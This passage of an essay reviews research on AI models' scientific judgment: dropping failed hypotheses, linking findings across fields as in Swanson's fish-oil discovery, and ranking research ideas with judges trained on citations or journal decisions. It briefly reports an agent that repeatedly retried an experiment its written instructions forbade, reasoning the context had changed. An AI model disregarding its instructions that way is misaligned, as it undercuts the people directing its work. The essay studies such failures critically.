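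### Noticing a failure in progress

Judgment also includes seeing that the current approach is failing. Here wide reading can be a handicap.

*Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (Ding and Li, 2025) describes an April 2024 test in which GPT-4 used a simulated genetics laboratory to work out how three genes, P, I and O, control the production of an enzyme in bacteria. The task resembled a famous textbook case in which P switches production on, but in the simulation P did nothing. GPT-4 recognised the textbook case, proposed five hypotheses at once, including the textbook role for P, and planned all 12 experiments in one batch. The results did not support its hypothesis about P, but GPT-4 kept it, planned no further experiments and confidently concluded that its findings agreed with the textbook.

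GPT-4 scored 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. People who had done the same task in a 1997 study averaged 1.67, with a standard deviation of 1. The human lead was modest, and Ding and Li ran only two sessions with a model that is now very old. Bisht and colleagues cite the experiment in arguing that a model cannot learn when to abandon a hypothesis from a literature of successes. But Ding and Li did not vary the model's training data, so we cannot conclude from their experiment that a lack of failures in that data caused the problem. GPT-4 may have relied on the textbook more than the data from the task.

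A better experiment with much newer models supports that explanation. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave AI agents multiple-choice questions about data on gene activity in single cells, then edited the data to support a different answer. Agents running Claude models followed the edited data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. On ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li also replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. The share of runs that followed the edited data rose from 58% to 93%, so the agents had already been able to analyse the data.

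Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict between the data and well-established biology. Distrusting data because of such a conflict can be sensible, but a scientist who did so would have mentioned it. The chemist can easily check whether a model's conclusion comes from the results or from the literature by hiding the names of the variables.

The problem also appears outside genetics. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains, using models from 2024 and 2025. In 68% of the runs analysed for reasoning, the agent gathered evidence and then did not use it. The agent revised a belief because a result had refuted it in only 26% of these runs. Ignoring a result may do little harm in a routine procedure, but agents also left evidence unused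 in 60% of runs on tasks that required testing hypotheses. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports a similar weakness in machine-learning research. Experts found the agents' first hypotheses cogent and interesting, but the agents struggled to find a new approach once experiments had falsified those hypotheses.

### Making failures cheap to find

Lee argues that leaving failures unpublished used to be reasonable. If finding a report of a failed experiment took longer than repeating the experiment, there was little point in writing the report. Language models can search huge numbers of reports in minutes, so a report of a failure could now save other researchers months. On this view, publication bias is a reason to publish more failures, and models' breadth would become more valuable as the record improved.

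Somebody has to write the reports, but researchers get little credit for failures and may not want to help competitors. Lee also warns that many careless reports could be worse than none, since a badly run experiment can discourage people from a good idea.

A laboratory can train a model on its own logs without waiting for journals to change. The chemistry results suggest this could work for narrow predictions, such as whether a reaction will produce crystals. AI companies could do the same with logs of their failed training runs. There seems to be no public test of whether that improves a model's choice of research projects, though companies would have good reasons to keep such a result private.

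AI agents can also record their own failures. In *EvoScientist* (2026), a model reads the report of each experiment, decides whether the research direction has failed and stores the reasons for later use. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes a stricter design. One agent writes up each failed attempt from the files it left behind, so the record does not depend on the failed agent's own account. Before the next experiment, another agent must accept or reject each record and explain why, citing the specific failure.

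There are good reasons to be that strict. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent with written instructions not to retry training a model for 100 epochs (passes through the data), which had already failed. It tried this at least six or so more times across several runs, reasoning that "this time the context is different". Asking whether the context has changed is right, as the softer polymer shows, but the agent kept getting the answer wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues likewise found that giving agents partial transcripts of failed runs had little effect on their success. Such transcripts may not explain what went wrong.

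Requiring an agent to state what it has learned changes its behaviour. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. With a protocol that tied each hypothesis to evidence and a verdict, it made explicit updates. This does not show that the agent chose better experiments afterwards. Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that software around a model can fix its reasoning, since the choice of software accounted for only 1.5% of the explained variation in success. But they compared two general-purpose designs, neither built around a memory of failures.

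If private logs do turn out to improve judgment, the improvement will come mostly from execution, and the advantage will go to whoever has run the most experiments and kept the best records, as it did at Haverford. Wide reading would still help a model explain why a coating cracked and what would have to change before it was worth trying again. Such reading would matter more if laboratories pooled their logs. Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry in which AI systems would automatically enter every hypothesis before testing it, which would also leave a record of the failures. A model searching such a registry could find failures from thousands of laboratories, but only if those laboratories were willing to share them.

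## Connecting findings from separate fields

The third project on the battery chemist's list looked hopeless until the model suggested a method that engineers use to inspect ship hulls. Someone who reads about only one of these fields would miss the connection. Breadth ought to give the model a large advantage here, because no person can keep up with more than a few fields.

### Swanson's method

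In 1986 Don Swanson, of the University of Chicago's library school, showed how to search for such connections deliberately. If one set of papers links A to B, another links B to C, and nobody has linked A to C, a link between A and C is a hypothesis to test. Researchers now call this method literature-based discovery.

Swanson's first case began with Raynaud's syndrome (A), in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a tool for such searches, retraces his steps. A few researchers had reported that Raynaud's patients had thicker blood and stiffer red blood cells than usual (B). Swanson then searched the literature on blood for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil (C) makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Together, the two literatures suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed.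 The direction of each link matters, because if fish oil had thickened the blood, the same chain would have predicted that it makes Raynaud's worse.

Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah soon ran a clinical trial. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported the results. They randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of fish oil or olive oil, and timed how long cold took to stop blood flow in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, the form not caused by another disease, the cold test stopped producing attacks in five of 11 who took fish oil and one of nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

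Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, counted the trial as support for the method, but the support is modest. If fish oil did nothing and six of those 20 primary patients were going to improve anyway, at least five of the six would still have been assigned to the fish-oil group about 12% of the time.

The connection also led to little further work. In *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, Wren (2004) searched for papers on Raynaud's and fish oil and found only five. Three were about text mining, one was the trial, and one found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with another disease.

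Wren also tested whether a program would have picked out the fish-oil connection. The program took 12.9 million medical records and linked any two terms that appeared in the same title or abstract, which gave a network of about 113,000 diseases, drugs, genes and other terms. Any two terms with a shared neighbour but no direct link are candidates for Swanson's method. But a few terms, such as "blood", link to so many others that almost any starting term is two steps away from most of the network.

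The program therefore had to rank the candidates. When it counted shared neighbours, fish oil came 1,025th on the list for Raynaud's, and general terms such as "females" tended to rank near the top. A second method favoured terms that appear together more often than chance would predict. Its lists looked more sensible, but fish oil fell to 1,512th. Magnesium, which Swanson had connected with migraine in 1988, came 166th and 458th on the two migraine lists. These positions are all in the top 2% of the network, so the rankings helped, but a researcher working down either Raynaud's list would have passed more than a thousand other terms before reaching fish oil.

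It is hard to know how well later programs do on new problems. According to *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, researchers almost always evaluated these programs by trying to reproduce Swanson's earliest findings. A program can pass that test without being good at finding unknown connections.

### Patel's question

In 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why language models had not done what Swanson did. *Dwarkesh's Question*, on Marginal Revolution, quotes him as saying that models had memorised almost everything people have written without making "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice two findings that together point to a cure. In an April 2025 interview with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo,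 he gave the link between magnesium and migraine as an example.

The simplest explanation is that nobody had asked the models for such connections. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, offered it as a quip in 2023 but later found it less convincing. Gwern points out in *LLM Daydreaming* that tens of millions of people had used chatbots seriously by then, so at least a few discoveries should have turned up.

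A better answer is that someone can know two facts without thinking of them together. Alexander's example is the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", which all come from an old root meaning something like luck. English speakers know all four words, but few notice the connection until they see them side by side. Models have a similar problem because they write by predicting what is likely to come next. Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, said in his June 2026 interview with Patel, *Grant Sanderson*, that a valuable connection is by its nature an unlikely continuation. Kokotajlo's explanation was that developers had not trained models to make such connections, and had mostly not tried to build software that would prompt them to.

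Alexander also argued that people rarely make these discoveries. Patel disagreed, citing David Anthony, who noticed that languages from India to Europe share words for "wheel", "cart" and "horse". People have had these technologies for only about 6,000 years, so Anthony inferred that the languages descend from a single group that lived within that time. Genetic evidence supported this about a decade later. Alexander replied that Anthony had thought about the subject for years and at some point got lucky. But most people, unlike models, have never read both halves of the connection, so the rarity of such discoveries among people does not fully explain why models had made none.

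The last answer is that the search is vast. Ten million papers form about 5 × 10^13 pairs. At one second per pair, one model would need 1.6 million years to check them all. A million copies could finish in about 19 months, but at a tenth of a cent per pair, the search would cost $50 billion. Some discoveries require combining three papers, and there are more than 10^20 sets of three.

Scientists avoid most of this search by following hunches about what could be relevant. Alexander compares scientists to a chess engine, which cannot examine every sequence of moves and so uses rough rules to discard most of them. On this view, models had the knowledge but lacked a sense of which combinations deserved attention.

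In May 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto raised the same puzzle in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026). He found it strange that AI was not already making big discoveries, given that models had superhuman knowledge of existing mathematics, had strong reasoning abilities and never got tired. He had no explanation, and added that nobody really knows what makes human mathematicians good at mathematics.

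### Sampling pairs and filtering the results

Gwern proposes having models search for connections in the background, as people seem to do when their minds wander. A program draws two items at random from a store of facts. One model, the generator, looks for a non-obvious link between them, and a second, the critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds the best results to the store, where they can be drawn again, so it can build combinations of three or more ideas while combining only two at a time.

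Gwern expects almost all the pairs drawn to be useless, and guesses that the process could make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use. Drawing pairs only from related topics would be cheaper, but might leave out the distant pairs that matter most.

The proposal depends on ideas being easier to judge than to produce. Even if they are, good pairs are so rare that the critic would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose one pair in a million leads to something worthwhile, and the critic accepts 90% of the good ideas and only 0.1% of the bad ones. From a billion pairs, it would accept 900 good ideas and about a million bad ones. For half of the accepted ideas to be good, it could accept only about one in a million of the bad ones. Accepted ideas also go back into the store, so the bad ones would be used in later combinations. Gwern recognises this danger and suggests that ideas may need outside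 review before the program saves them.

The critic therefore needs the judgment that the process was supposed to provide. Wide reading helps the generator and helps the critic recognise existing ideas, but it is less clear that it helps the critic tell which new ideas matter. Unlike experts, the model judges that Sinhahajari and colleagues tested did not mark down narrow questions. Models' preference for ideas that bridge two topics would especially handicap the critic here, since every candidate bridges two topics.

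A quick outside check would make the critic's job much easier, but medicine does not have one. The fish-oil trial took 17 weeks to test a single candidate, so nobody could work through Wren's list that way. But in mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof automatically, which may be one reason AI's clearest successes at connecting fields have come from there.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

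By June 2026, Patel thought AI had passed the test in the original question. The example was OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture a month earlier. According to Quanta Magazine, the model built its counterexample with tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Mathematicians then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, so the connection was useful beyond the first problem.

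Sanderson distinguishes three ways an AI might solve a famous problem. It could connect ideas that already exist in separate fields, build a new theory, or follow a very long chain of reasoning without a new theory. Breadth should help most with connecting ideas.

AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October 2026 by combining ideas that mathematicians already knew. The Riemann hypothesis is about a function whose zeros govern how prime numbers are spread out, and it states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line in the middle of a strip. The "quasi" version states only that they stay at least some fixed distance from the strip's edges. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one needed none. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology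 called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Even Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, who had pioneered some of the techniques in the proof, had not found this way of combining them with the rest.

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November is much harder to classify. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines long and that nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas useful elsewhere. Alpöge also tried to produce a readable version, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he called it unreadable, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

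This proof also offers some evidence of a connection. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account of guiding the search towards a setting where two ideas might work together, and of Claude making a crucial suggestion late in the argument. If that account is right, a person did much of the work of deciding where to look. Long reasoning clearly mattered as well. Only six months earlier, Castelvecchi had reported that AI proofs were at most three or four pages long.

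Reasoning for longer helps a model connect ideas, because a model that can test more combinations is more likely to find one that works. In August 2026, Claude raised the share of the zeros known to lie on Riemann's line to at least 67.2%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself vet its approaches. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended byproduct of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The process is similar to Gwern's generator and critic, except that Claude was working on one problem and could find out whether each idea worked, so it did not need very good judgment about which idea to try first.

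Some results required building something new. TheZvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, lists a construction of non-sofic groups, algebraic objects that mathematicians had not known to exist. But constructing an object that answers an old question is much less than founding a new theory. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying in August that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

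Breadth cannot explain the timing of these advances. Models in 2023 had presumably been trained on text about many of the same well-known ideas, but could not combine them into a proof like the one in October. Longer reasoning and more thorough checking probably explain it better. Breadth may still have been necessary, but in mathematics it did not produce major new connections until models could also carry out long arguments. The Erdős literature finds came earlier, but most of the work in those cases was already in print.

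The proofs are also weak evidence about whether AI can choose good problems, because people chose these problems. Riemann posed his hypothesis in 1859 and Erdős posed the unit distance problem in 1946, and generations of mathematicians had since agreed that both were important. Swanson, by contrast, had to find the question as well as the connection, because nobody had asked whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's. Mark Sellke of OpenAI told Castelvecchi that deciding which problems to study is more of a judgement call, and that people would keep doing it for a while.

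A model's training data may even make it worse at choosing problems. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who used GPT-5.2 on many Erdős problems, found that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they had to word their prompts to make the problem seem easier than it was. The model may have learned from its training data that open problems are usually too hard to solve. If it had been choosing problems for itself, it might have passed over some that it could solve.

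Patel suggested that coming up with interesting problems could be the next test for AI. Sanderson doubted that anyone could turn this into a benchmark, and expected the first sign of success to be mathematicians saying that a model had helped them decide what to work on. The history of algebra shows why scoring is difficult. Joseph-Louis Lagrange suspected that symmetry was the right way to study whether a general formula exists for fifth-degree equations, but did not settle the question. About fifty years later, Évariste Galois developed the idea much further, but the academy rejected his papers. Mathematicians took roughly a century to agree on the idea's value, so a test based on expert opinion at the time would have marked it as a failure.

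## Ranking research directions by their promise

The battery chemist's model has ruled out two of the five projects and must now rank the other three. No paper reports which will work best, but the model has read how thousands of similar projects turned out. General models have had mixed success at using this kind of reading to rank projects, but training them on the outcomes of a few thousand earlier papers or ideas often improves their rankings a lot.

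### Ranking from reading alone

*TastyBench*, released in December 2025, tested whether models can predict which of two papers will gather citations faster. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024, all on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, by how quickly they gathered citations over 15 months. A model reduced each abstract to its core idea, without the results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and their choices produced a second ranking. The score was the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

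Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly. Asking them which project to pursue instead of which paper had gathered citations faster made no difference, and longer summaries of the methods helped little. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 only when it could read each paper's whole introduction and methods section, which often discuss the results. But this was a hard version of the task, because the papers addressed nearly the same problem and all had at least 20 citations, so none was an obvious failure. Nobody tested people on it, so the models may have done no worse than an expert would.

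In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) included human judges in a study of management research. They turned 120 recent articles into short pitches that gave the research question and the theory behind it, without the methods, results, authors or journal. Experts had sorted the journals into four tiers of prestige, and the judges had to say which tier each pitch came from.

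| Judge | Pitches in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
| 11 frontier models from March 2026, average | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 | 38.8% |
| 174 junior researchers, average | 31.7% |
| 48 editors and editorial board members, average | 36.2% |
| Majority vote of the editors and board members | 41.6% |

The average model was about as good as a junior researcher. The majority vote looks better than it should, because Gong and colleagues left out 31 pitches where the vote was tied, and those were probably the hard ones.

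Many of the models' errors came from leniency. Six of the 11 never put a pitch in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of them in the same tier. The models did much better when comparing two pitches. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast picked the one from the higher tier in 74% to 79% of 300 pairs, where guessing gives 50%. They could often identify the stronger pitch but were worse at judging how strong a pitch had to be for a top journal. The chemist should therefore ask the models to compare projects instead of grading each one.

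Researchers need to propose good ideas as well as rank other people's, though ranking is easier to score. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, had 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. They call the test SnyderBench, after the political economist James Snyder. They gave each model summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste and ran it 15 times, producing more than 260 usable proposals in total. AI graders and doctoral students then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which question's answer would add more to our understanding of something important in American politics.

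GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time, often because it simply compared states that had adopted a policy with states that had not. Almost every frontier model released since January 2026 has beaten Snyder on design. A Chinese news report, *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a 93% win rate on design. On the choice of question, no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder.

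The comparison probably exaggerates the contrast between design and questions. Many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since become much stricter about evidence of cause and effect, so a model trained on recent work has an advantage in design. Snyder had an advantage on questions because Hall and Myers chose highly cited papers. Most political scientists' questions might also compare poorly with the ones in those papers.

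The doctoral students also did not agree consistently about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether question quality is a meaningful target in such a field, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. Blind grading makes the second explanation unlikely, unless the graders could recognise AI writing. The models' losses can still be meaningful despite the low agreement. If each grader independently chose Snyder's question 60% of the time, two graders would agree on only 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), barely above the 50% expected by chance, yet the models would still lose on average. But with graders this inconsistent, the fact that Fable 5.1 was the only winner among 19 models is weak evidence that it has better taste than the rest.

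Models do better at choosing experiments once someone has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed each experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model used the result to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, meaning it reached the same score with less than half the compute. With only eight problems, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37. Choosing experiments this way is also a different skill from ranking the chemist's projects, because the model could learn from each result before choosing again.

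Less capable models seem to have the opposite weakness. Zhong and colleagues compared AI proposals with papers that human researchers published in 2026, and found that the proposals matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their concrete approaches. Experts who did not know the source rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human work on expected success. The six models in the study included small, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In SnyderBench, too, models designed weak studies until 2026, so study design may be the part of research judgment that improves most as models get stronger.

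For proposals in AI safety research, Anthropic has built a benchmark that scores models mainly by how often they agree with experienced researchers.

### Training a judge on citations

A model's training data includes many papers but few clear statements of which papers did better than others. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method that gives the model these comparisons directly.

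1. **Build pairs of papers.** The team started with 2.1 million preprints published up to the end of 2024. Raw citation counts depend heavily on a paper's field and age, so they paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date. They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of the higher count. Papers with 40 and 25 citations would make a pair, but papers with 40 and 30 would not. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.
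2. **Train a judge.** A model reads the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers, reasons about them and names the one it expects to have more citations. It does this eight times for each pair, and reinforcement learning rewards the correct answers. A pair teaches nothing if all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong.
3. **Use the judge to train an idea generator.** A second model reads a highly cited recent paper and proposes eight ideas for follow-up work. The judge compares every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it won, so an idea with five wins earns 0.71.

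To test the judge, Tong and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if it was right both times. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random scores 25%, not 50%, and one that always picks the paper shown first scores zero. The table gives the results for their main model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

| What the judge had to predict | Before training | After training |
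|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations in mathematics, trained only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Citations in physics, trained only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Citations in biology, a field outside the training data | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention, such as news and social media | 78.1% | 86.3% |

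Memory cannot explain the gains, because accuracy also rose from 69.6% to 81.4% on papers published after the release of the original Qwen3 model. But many of the test pairs were fairly easy to judge. For papers published up to 2024, the two citation counts had to differ by at least 32 and by at least half of the higher count. Each ICLR pair matched a paper from the top tenth of the ratings with one from the bottom tenth, typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale. The judge can usually tell a hit from an ordinary paper, but the chemist's three remaining projects may be much closer in promise.

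General models also did well on this test. Without any training on citation pairs, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%, only 1.1 percentage points behind the trained judge, and it was ahead in computer science. A majority vote of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached 84.4%. These results are much better than those in *TastyBench*, probably because the gaps between papers were larger and the models were given full abstracts, which usually mention results. The frontier models' training data may also have included information about the success of some of the older papers.

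The evidence on idea generation is weaker. Three frontier models voted on which ideas would gather more citations, and they chose the trained generator's ideas over those of the same model before training in 81.5% of cases. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained judge to give the rewards, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from practice at winning comparisons, and less from the citation data. The generator learned to write proposals that models predict will be highly cited, but nobody has carried out any of them, and some may not work.

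### Training on journal decisions and experimental results

Gong and colleagues fine-tuned four models to predict a different outcome, the tier of the journal that had accepted each article. After training on 4,479 management pitches labelled by tier, the models put 55.0% to 59.2% of the test pitches in the right tier, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of editors. The most accurate was a Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters.

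The team repeated this in seven other social sciences, with about 2,100 to 5,600 examples per field. The best model's score in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Without this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 averaged 34% and 31% across all eight fields. Fine-tuning the smallest OpenAI model cost about $10 per field. The trained models' confidence was also a useful guide to their accuracy. On average, they were right about 95% of the time on the tenth of the pitches where they were most confident.

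A score of 85.5% in psychology is suspiciously high if the model is judging quality alone. Journals differ in topic and style as well as prestige, and a model could learn which journals tend to publish which kinds of question. A test with shortened management pitches suggests that small models relied heavily on such cues. After Gong and colleagues removed much of the theoretical framing, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so most of what it had learned must have concerned the ideas themselves.

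Two other teams trained models on experimental results rather than on citations or editors' decisions. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave a model descriptions of two methods, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which would win on most of a set of benchmarks. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs raised its accuracy on later ideas from 51.9% to 77%. GPT-4.1 may have had some skill before fine-tuning, though Wen and colleagues describe its original score as no better than guessing. They counted a pair as correct only if the model chose the winner in both orders of presentation, so guessing would have scored 25%.

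Searching the literature helped the untrained model, GPT-4.1, only when it used summaries of full papers. On 600 test pairs, these summaries raised its accuracy from 42% to 53%, while abstracts alone lowered it to 39% and made the model favour older ideas. Access to the details of past work evidently matters for this kind of forecast, but it helped much less than training on outcomes.

The trained system also beat human experts in language processing. It was right on 29 of 45 pairs, against 22 for majority votes of five researchers who worked on the topic, but the sample was small and the gap could be luck. When Wen and colleagues tried the system on unpublished ideas that other researchers had implemented, it was right on 21 of 33 pairs, and someone guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. This test is fairer than the main one, which paired methods from the same paper.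 A paper's new method usually wins, so a model could score well by recognising which method was new. However, Wen and colleagues checked for this and found about the same accuracy whether the newer idea had won or lost.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar results with a much smaller model. Its dataset contains 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards in language processing. After training, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, while GPT-5 scored 61.1% without this training. The training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards, so the small model could learn which kinds of method tended to win on each. The explanations generated by one version sometimes gave "more recent" as a reason for preferring an idea, although the descriptions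 contained no dates.

### Why small trained models beat better-read ones

A model with 4 or 8 billion parameters cannot retain nearly as much of the literature as GPT-5. If breadth were the main limit on these rankings, a few thousand examples would not be enough for the small model to overtake the large one. The frontier models must have lacked something other than knowledge of the literature.

Breadth still matters. When Tong and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models of different sizes the same training, accuracy rose from 61.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 81.5% for the 32-billion-parameter one. Larger models reason better as well as knowing more, so breadth may not explain the whole gain. In the management study, GPT-4.1 was no better than the smallest Qwen3 model at sorting management pitches after training. But it scored higher on other social sciences, 37.9% against 32.4%, and did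 well on the shortened pitches. Broad knowledge may give a model little advantage on the exact task it was trained for, but more when the task changes.

Training may work by drawing out knowledge the model already had. The management results allow a rough estimate of how much was already there. Before training, GPT-4.1 picked the better of two pitches 76% of the time, but it did no better than chance at sorting them into four tiers. Suppose the model assigns each pitch a score, the average score rises by the same amount from one tier to the next, and scores within a tier follow a bell curve. With the best boundaries between tiers, a model that picks the better pitch 76% of the time could then sort about 44% of pitches correctly. After training, GPT-4.1 picked the better pitch 84% of the time. By the same calculation, it could sort about 53% correctly, close to the 55% it achieved.

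On this estimate, about two thirds of GPT-4.1's improvement, from 25% to 44%, came from learning where the tiers begin, and the rest came from judging better which pitch was stronger. The first gain may not require training, because a tester could have the untrained model compare the 120 pitches two at a time, rank them all and cut the list into four equal groups.

Other evidence suggests that the benefit of training depends on what a model already knows. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the same 6,000 pairs as GPT-4.1, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. GPT-3.5 was a weaker model, and its knowledge of AI research ended in 2021. Mule and colleagues trained a Llama model of the same size as their Qwen3 model on the same pairs, and it reached only 56.5%. If the verdicts alone were enough, these models should have gained more.

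The second explanation is that verdicts add information that reading did not provide. This fits the finding that much of the benefit disappears outside the field of training. After training on management, GPT-4.1 averaged 37.9% on the other seven social sciences, while models trained on each field's own decisions averaged between 58% and 65%. Mule and colleagues tested their models on recent work outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. The best versions scored between 45.7% and 49.1%, compared with 46.0% for GPT-5, so the small models' lead over GPT-5 had almost vanished.

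Verdicts also go out of date. A model trained on management decisions from 2015 to 2020 sorted 46.7% of the new pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent decisions. It put about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, probably because competition for space in the best journals had increased. The model could not have worked out how good a pitch now had to be to reach the top tier from general knowledge of what makes a good study.

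The evidence from citations is less clear. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did about as well in physics after training only on computer science (79.1%) as after training on every field (79.4%). But the main Qwen3 model scored 70.9% in physics after training on computer science alone and 81.2% after training on every field. Some of what models learn from citations is evidently general, such as giving the same answer when the order of a pair is reversed, or preferring ideas that many people could use. Accuracy also kept rising as Tong and colleagues added more pairs, whereas we would expect the gains to level off early if training merely brought out an existing ability.

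Longer reasoning does not replace training on past verdicts, at least for predicting journal tiers. Across all eight social sciences, GPT-5.5 scored 31.2% with extended reasoning and 32.3% without it. Gong and colleagues also trained a model by rewarding it for reasoning to the right tier. It scored 40.3% in management, well below the models that had learned from labelled examples. If the models already knew the fields' standards and only needed time to apply them, extended reasoning should have helped.

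Both explanations seem partly right. A model learns from wide reading to judge fairly well which of two ideas is stronger, and it learns from verdicts what a particular field rewards at a particular time. The battery chemist would probably gain more from a model trained on a few thousand outcomes in battery research than from one that had read another million papers.

### Whether citations and acceptances measure merit

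A judge trained on citations may have learned to recognize popularity rather than quality, since famous researchers and fashionable topics attract citations. Gong and colleagues add that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal, so a reviewer cannot use them to judge a new idea. They concede that journal tier is not a measure of merit either, and that a model trained on it may learn editors' preference for safe, incremental work. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* criticizes both citations and journal tier on similar grounds, citing research which found that they reflect visibility and networks more than quality.

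Prestige alone does not explain the citation judge's success, so the judge must have been using something about the papers themselves. Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs in which both papers involved the same computer science professor, came from the same subfield and appeared in the same three months, and another 245 in which the papers had closely related topics. Training improved both Qwen3 models by 8 to 12 percentage points on these pairs.

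The judge could still be picking up on fashion. It predicted online attention with 86.3% accuracy, slightly higher than its accuracy on citations, though the tests differed in difficulty. Good work and catchy topics may both attract citations and attention. Citations from the first few years also miss ideas whose value takes longer to emerge, such as Galois's work on symmetry.

Judging models against researchers' own choices avoids counting citations but has problems too. *Eliciting Research Taste* gave eight models a project's goal and results and asked them to choose between the next step its authors had recommended and a plausible one from a similar paper. Depending on the model, they chose the authors' step in both orders in 45.0% to 67.5% of 80 pairs. Always picking the option worded more like the project's description would have matched the authors in 80% of pairs. Authors tend to recommend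 more of what they are already doing, which is not always the most valuable next step.

The directions a research community chooses seem to be some evidence of which directions are good. In the expert review by Zhong and colleagues, the AI proposals that resembled no human paper from 2026 received the lowest ratings. If researchers were only following fashion, the experts should have seen some of those proposals as missed opportunities. But the experts belonged to the same community and may have shared its blind spots.

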